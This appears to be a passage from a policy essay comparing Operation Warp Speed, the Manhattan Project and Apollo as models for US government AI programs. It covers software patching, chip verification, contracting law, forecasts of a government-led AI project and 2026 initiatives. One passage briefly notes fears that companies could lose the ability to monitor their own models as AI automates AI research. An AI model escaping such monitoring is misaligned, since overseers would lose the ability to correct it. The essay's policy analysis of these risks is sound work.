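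**Patching public software** fits best. Much of the economy runs on open-source code, which anyone may use and few users pay to maintain. AI can now find and fix flaws in this code, but it can also help attackers find them. Fist and colleagues recommend Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to give defenders AI tools and free computing power. They also recommend the Great Refactor, which would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaws. In August 2026 they estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which set a deadline about four months away.

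For a patching program, the work on the Y2K bug may be a closer precedent than the vaccines. D'Souza and colleagues class that work as an infrastructure mission because it spread a known fix instead of inventing one. It cost $183 billion in 2023 dollars, far more than Operation Warp Speed. The comparison also suggests that a patching program is most likely to fail at installation, because a patch does nothing until someone installs it, and hospitals and water companies can be slow to do that. A program that measured its progress by patches written would repeat the mistake Slaoui and Perna made when they counted doses shipped.

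Verification means checking what another company or country is doing with its AI chips without seeing its secrets, for instance by measuring a data center's power use. Governments would need it to trust each other's promises about AI. Fist and colleagues want the government and industry to set up shared test equipment, run prize competitions and build a pilot data center. They also call for "multiple parallel bets", which resembles Operation Warp Speed's vaccine portfolio, though they never mention the program. They say the field is in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it by some optimistic counts. Buying the equipment is a matter of execution, but researchers still have to discover how to make the methods hold up against a government determined to cheat.

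The work may also be too small to justify a program like Operation Warp Speed. Fist and colleagues think a good cluster of chips for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. D'Souza and colleagues would leave a job that small to a single agency. They are probably right, since it needs a budget line and a competent manager but not a general with direct access to the White House.

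The same is roughly true of a secure data center that could keep foreign spies away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates that a first facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and require no research breakthroughs. Companies underinvest in this kind of security because each fears falling behind the others while it builds. The data center is therefore one of the few AI projects that clearly pass both Azar's test and the market test, and it would cost well under one percent of what the vaccines did.

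Some of the report's recommendations for biological defense copy Operation Warp Speed. Fist and colleagues want BARDA to promise to buy antivirals that work against many viruses, and Congress to pay for factories that stay ready between pandemics, as Slaoui had urged. Their reason is that AI may make it easier to create a dangerous virus.

### Which legal tools carry over

The government already uses Other Transaction Authority for AI. In June 2025 the Defense Department signed a prototype agreement under it with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, and the following month it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes the process for buying new technology under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders as faster but riskier. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) asks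 Congress to extend the authority to the whole government, arguing that a slow purchasing process delays or kills AI projects.

These agreements make it easier to buy AI, but they give the government much less influence than it had over vaccines. In 2020 it was the main customer and had billions of dollars to spend, whereas $200 million is a small sum to a leading AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended the contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued (Stephens, 2026). Flexible contracting rules let the two sides write whatever terms they like, but they don't ensure the kind of agreement on goals that the government had with the vaccine companies.

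In 2020, officials used the Defense Production Act to move vaccine makers up the queue for filters and bags. Its role in AI has been very different. Fist and colleagues recount that in January 2024 the government used the act to make leading AI companies hand over information about their work. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalized it. During the 2026 dispute, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Pentagon also threatened to use the act to force the company to drop its restrictions. Using the act to change what a company's product will do is much more doubtful legally.

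The act's original use would carry over best to electricity. The Institute's 2025 proposal to give data centers priority for turbines and transformers would make other buyers wait longer, as the vaccine ratings did. The act's lending and investment powers are more promising because they can add supply, and Fist and colleagues would use them to expand American production of grid equipment.

Emergency Use Authorization has no real counterpart in AI, because no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. The government still has some informal influence. It runs a 30-day early-access program for new models, and it restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

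Congress could still create an approval step. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would among other things require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, though that provision would not require them to get approval before release. If Congress did require such approval, it would be worth designing an emergency route, and the FDA's insistence on large trials in 2020 would be a good precedent for keeping that route rigorous.

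Until then, the slow federal steps that matter to AI involve land and power. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A government wanting to copy the FDA's overlapping reviews could start with these steps, although many of the obstacles are state and local. New York, for example, has paused permits for the largest new data centers.

### Is speed the right aim?

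D'Souza and colleagues defend the program's lavish spending by arguing that in a crisis, failure does far more harm than wasted money. That argument is convincing for a vaccine, because a safe vaccine that arrives early does almost no harm, but it is much less convincing for a technology that could itself cause the next crisis.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They think the companies are close to handing AI research to AI systems. Fist and colleagues find some evidence that this is true, but less evidence about how dangerous it would be. They mainly fear that new means of attack would arrive before defenses against them, and that companies would lose the ability to monitor their own models. If the employees are right,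 a program to reach AIR-10 within a year would pursue the development that most needs care.

Fist and colleagues answer that the government can speed up some work while slowing other work. They define pacing as setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crosses one, the government gives it incentives to move researchers and computing power into safety, defenses or useful products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Better defenses would also raise the point at which anyone had to slow down, so on this view a Warp Speed for patching software and measures to slow automated research belong to the same policy.

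This seems right, if incomplete, and it is the best case for applying the program to AI. But the idea is harder to carry out than it sounds. Operation Patchlight depends on frontier models, so defenders need some of the progress that the brake would restrain. In biology the attacker has the advantage because, as Fist and colleagues point out, attacks depend more on knowledge, which AI can supply quickly, while defenses depend more on factories and equipment, which take time to build. A brake that binds only American companies would help Chinese ones. Fist and colleagues also warn that without good verification, governments would have to fall back on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

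## Should a government AI program look more like Warp Speed or the Manhattan Project?

The designers of Operation Warp Speed modeled it on the Manhattan Project. Robert Kadlec, a senior HHS official and one of the program's architects, confirmed this in a 2024 interview with D'Souza and colleagues. Two weeks before the launch, *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) described a "Manhattan Project-style effort." At the launch, President Trump said the country had seen nothing like it since the Manhattan Project, according to The Daily Signal's *'Operation Warp Speed' Seeks COVID-19 Vaccine by January*.

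Warp Speed mainly copied the Manhattan Project's practice of spending more money to save time. In 1942 nobody knew the best way to separate the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb from the common form. The Manhattan Project pursued three methods at once and built large plants for each before engineers had finished testing the methods. Its general, Leslie Groves, was the boss of its leading scientist, Robert Oppenheimer, whereas Warp Speed's Slaoui and Perna were more like equals.

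The two programs differed much more in who ended up with what.

| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The Army, with companies and universities as contractors | Drug companies, in their own or hired factories |
| Who owned the result | The government | The companies owned the vaccines, the government the doses it bought |
| Who bought it | Nobody; the government paid the costs and kept the bombs | The government, by the dose |
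| Secrecy | Secret from the public and most of Congress | Public goals and trial results, partly secret contracts |
| Cost in 2023 dollars | $37 billion | $21 billion |
| After success | A permanent nuclear weapons industry | Ordinary vaccine sales and ordinary bureaucracy |

D'Souza and colleagues base their cost comparison on the $18 billion figure for the vaccines. Operation Warp Speed's full cost was about $30 billion, or roughly $34 billion in 2023 dollars, which is close to the Manhattan Project's cost. But the US economy was much smaller in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost a little under 1 percent of a year's national output, and the same share today would be more than $250 billion.

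### Why the government could order vaccines but not a bomb

Operation Warp Speed could pay by the dose because a dose is a standard product. The FDA decided whether a vaccine worked, the government wanted hundreds of millions of doses, and a successful company could sell more abroad.

Nobody could have written a contract like that for the first atomic bomb. Physicists did not yet know which design would work, the government wanted only a few bombs, and it would never have let the maker sell one to anyone else. A company with only one legal customer risks building a plant and then being offered a price that barely covers its running costs. The simplest protection is for the customer to pay for the plant, as the Army did. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar.

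An AI model is somewhere in between. A company can sell millions of customers access to it, so it doesn't need the government's order to justify building it. But if a model could shut down an enemy's military networks, the government might want to be its only user. The government would then have to replace the income the company gave up, and would end up paying for the whole project. Much of the disagreement over the two approaches is about whether advanced AI will be more like a product or a weapon.

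### The case for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for a "Manhattan Project-like" AI program. The program would race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. But the tools the commission proposed were much closer to Operation Warp Speed's. It asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the highest priority rating on the supplies they needed. It did not ask the government to build or own the laboratories.

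Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something closer to the Manhattan Project in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to work through contracts or joint ventures with the AI companies, with the government in charge and the main researchers moved to a secure site. He thought a startup could not keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should control something with that much military power.

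Samuel Hammond, an economist, wanted the same kind of program for a different purpose. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed bringing the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety measures. The government would build highly secure data centers, cut off from the internet, where researchers could study dangerous models. Hammond's version best fits the previous section's worries about speed because it would give the companies somewhere to cooperate instead of racing, though they would have to trust each other with their plans.

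### The case against, and the Apollo alternative

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rival countries. The original project was hidden in remote places, but a modern one would need enormous data centers that China could easily see. If Chinese leaders believed the winner would dominate them permanently, they might sabotage the data centers or attack the power supply before the project finished.

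This is a serious objection, but it also applies to private companies, since a rival that feared superintelligence would have the same reason to sabotage a company that was about to build it. Calling the effort a Manhattan Project does make the threat more obvious and makes it harder for either government to treat the race as ordinary business.

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell argued in April 2025 that the Apollo program was a better model than the Manhattan Project. Apollo was also a race against a rival, but a civilian agency ran it in public and companies built most of the equipment. It was also far more expensive, at $177 billion in 2023 dollars according to D'Souza and colleagues. AGI has no finish line as visible as a person walking on the Moon. A country that came second to superintelligence might also fear for its survival, whereas losing the Moon race mostly hurt a country's prestige.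 Apollo therefore seems a better precedent for a program that uses AI openly, for example in science, than for a race to build the most capable model.

### How likely is a government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives numerical estimates on this question. It reports on the workshop of forecasters and policy experts that Laye used in his proposal. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies.

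The participants assumed that someone in the United States first builds AIR-10, the system that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished.

Over three hours online, the participants made their estimates alone and then saw one another's estimates and reasons. Next they saw historical data on 35 American technologies, discussed their disagreements and made final estimates. The researchers averaged the final estimates instead of asking the group to agree.

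The average was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The experts gave 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants also split the total by type of project:

| Type of government project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
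| Government legally compels a company | 3% |

They thought that if there were such a project, the military or an intelligence agency would control it with a probability of 46 percent.

The historical data suggested a higher probability. Governments led the work on 78 percent of the megaprojects in the sample and 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23 percent of past AI breakthroughs. A tool that weighted all five historical categories equally put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, most of them only slightly.

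The participants had good reasons to doubt that the government would develop AIR-10 itself. Four expected it to prefer a supporting role, because of its pro-market principles or its lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow government could organize anything. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it. Some also doubted that government laboratories could catch up, since they were far behind in computing power and even further behind in talent. However, three participants thought the government could be pushed to act if China nearly caught up with the United States or passed it.

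Eleven people are too few to settle the question, but the discussion hardly changed their minds, which suggests that the disagreement is deep. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher makes the objection about time look stronger now than it did in 2025.

A program modeled on Operation Warp Speed would probably not have counted as government-led. The government bought the vaccines, but no official could have ordered Pfizer to stop developing one. So the 34 percent is close to an estimate for the Manhattan model alone, and it is little evidence of whether the government will use contracts to speed up particular kinds of AI work.

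### What each model would do to companies, secrets and power

Under a Warp Speed approach, AI companies would keep their models and go on competing. The government would pay for specific things, such as patched software, and the companies could refuse. Under a Manhattan Project approach, they would lose control over their most important decisions. Participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* worried that rivals would work badly together in a consortium, that employees might resign if the government took over a company, and that military control might exclude the foreign researchers the leading laboratories depend on.

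Protection against theft is one of the main attractions of the Manhattan model, and one participant thought private contractors would have weaker cybersecurity than government laboratories. But the original project failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, from passing the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Guards and fences were little help because he was authorized to work there. The government could also provide much of this protection without taking over AI companies, by paying for secure data centers.

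Secrecy made oversight harder too. Only a few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing almost two weeks after he became president. Operation Warp Speed hid parts of its contracts, but auditors published reports on it while it was running, and FDA could refuse to authorize its products. A secret AI project would need some equivalent of FDA with access to the project's secrets, the power to stop a training run, and no stake in the project's success. Aschenbrenner is right that a chief executive with superintelligence would have too much power. A president and a few generals would at least be accountable, in principle, to voters and courts, but they already command the army and the police, and a secret project would make them much harder to check.

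The best argument for the Manhattan model is that a purchase contract can't give the government control of a product before it exists. If the first company to automate AI research could soon have a decisive military advantage, the important decision would be whether to start the training run, and buying the product afterward would be too late to affect it. A single project could also slow down without losing to an American competitor, which Warp Speed's six competing companies could not do.

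The best argument for the Warp Speed model is that the government doesn't have to know whether one AI system will be decisive. It can buy defenses and security now from the companies that already have the researchers, and stop if they don't work. The Manhattan Project was much harder to stop. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the plants and laboratories became a permanent industry. Warp Speed therefore seems the better starting point for the narrow jobs that meet its conditions. A race with China isn't enough on its own to justify the Manhattan model, which depends on the much stronger claim that one system will be decisive and that the government can recognize it in time.

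### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo program as the inspiration.

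The Genesis Mission's strongest link to the Manhattan Project is institutional, because the order puts the Department of Energy in charge, and the department's national laboratories grew out of the wartime project. Los Alamos and its offshoot Sandia lead 13 of the Genesis projects (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The department must combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one platform, and had 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version.

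The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That goal is very different from building a bomb or delivering 300 million vaccine doses, and nobody can measure it the way the FDA could judge a vaccine. The order asked for at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from nuclear fusion to biotechnology. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the mission had 297 projects by October 2026. It is a broad research program, whereas Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates to reach the same result.

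Genesis also started without the money that Azar considered essential. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget, at a time of deep cuts to federal research grants, and the order makes its instructions subject to available appropriations seven times. By July 2026 Horwath put the mission at $5 billion. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to its consortium in October. In 2020, by contrast, the government supported the companies in Warp Speed. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang.

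The Genesis order offers prizes and research partnerships but no advance purchases. It requires the Department of Energy to write rules on who will own the resulting inventions. The mission is not secret in the way the Manhattan Project was, although the order requires the department to vet users and protect classified data. Nobody announced Britain's partnership in the bomb project at the time, whereas the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* publicly named Japan as the first foreign partner in Genesis.

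### The Super Intelligence Force

Genesis is mainly about using AI. The government's latest effort to coordinate its policy on AI itself is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. The name follows an executive order from the previous week that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

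Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

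That reporting line is as short as Operation Warp Speed's, and putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests some of the Manhattan Project's concern with security. But *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. He asked it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers and religious groups. He announced no product for it to deliver, no scientist to lead the technical work and no role in building or owning AI models.

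For their part, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Fortune describes it as a way for companies to police themselves. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Vaccine makers also joined Warp Speed voluntarily, but they signed contracts, and the FDA could still keep their products off the market.

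The Pentagon, meanwhile, has been acquiring what the companies already make. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Three of the forecasting participants had expected companies to build the systems first and the government to acquire them afterwards.
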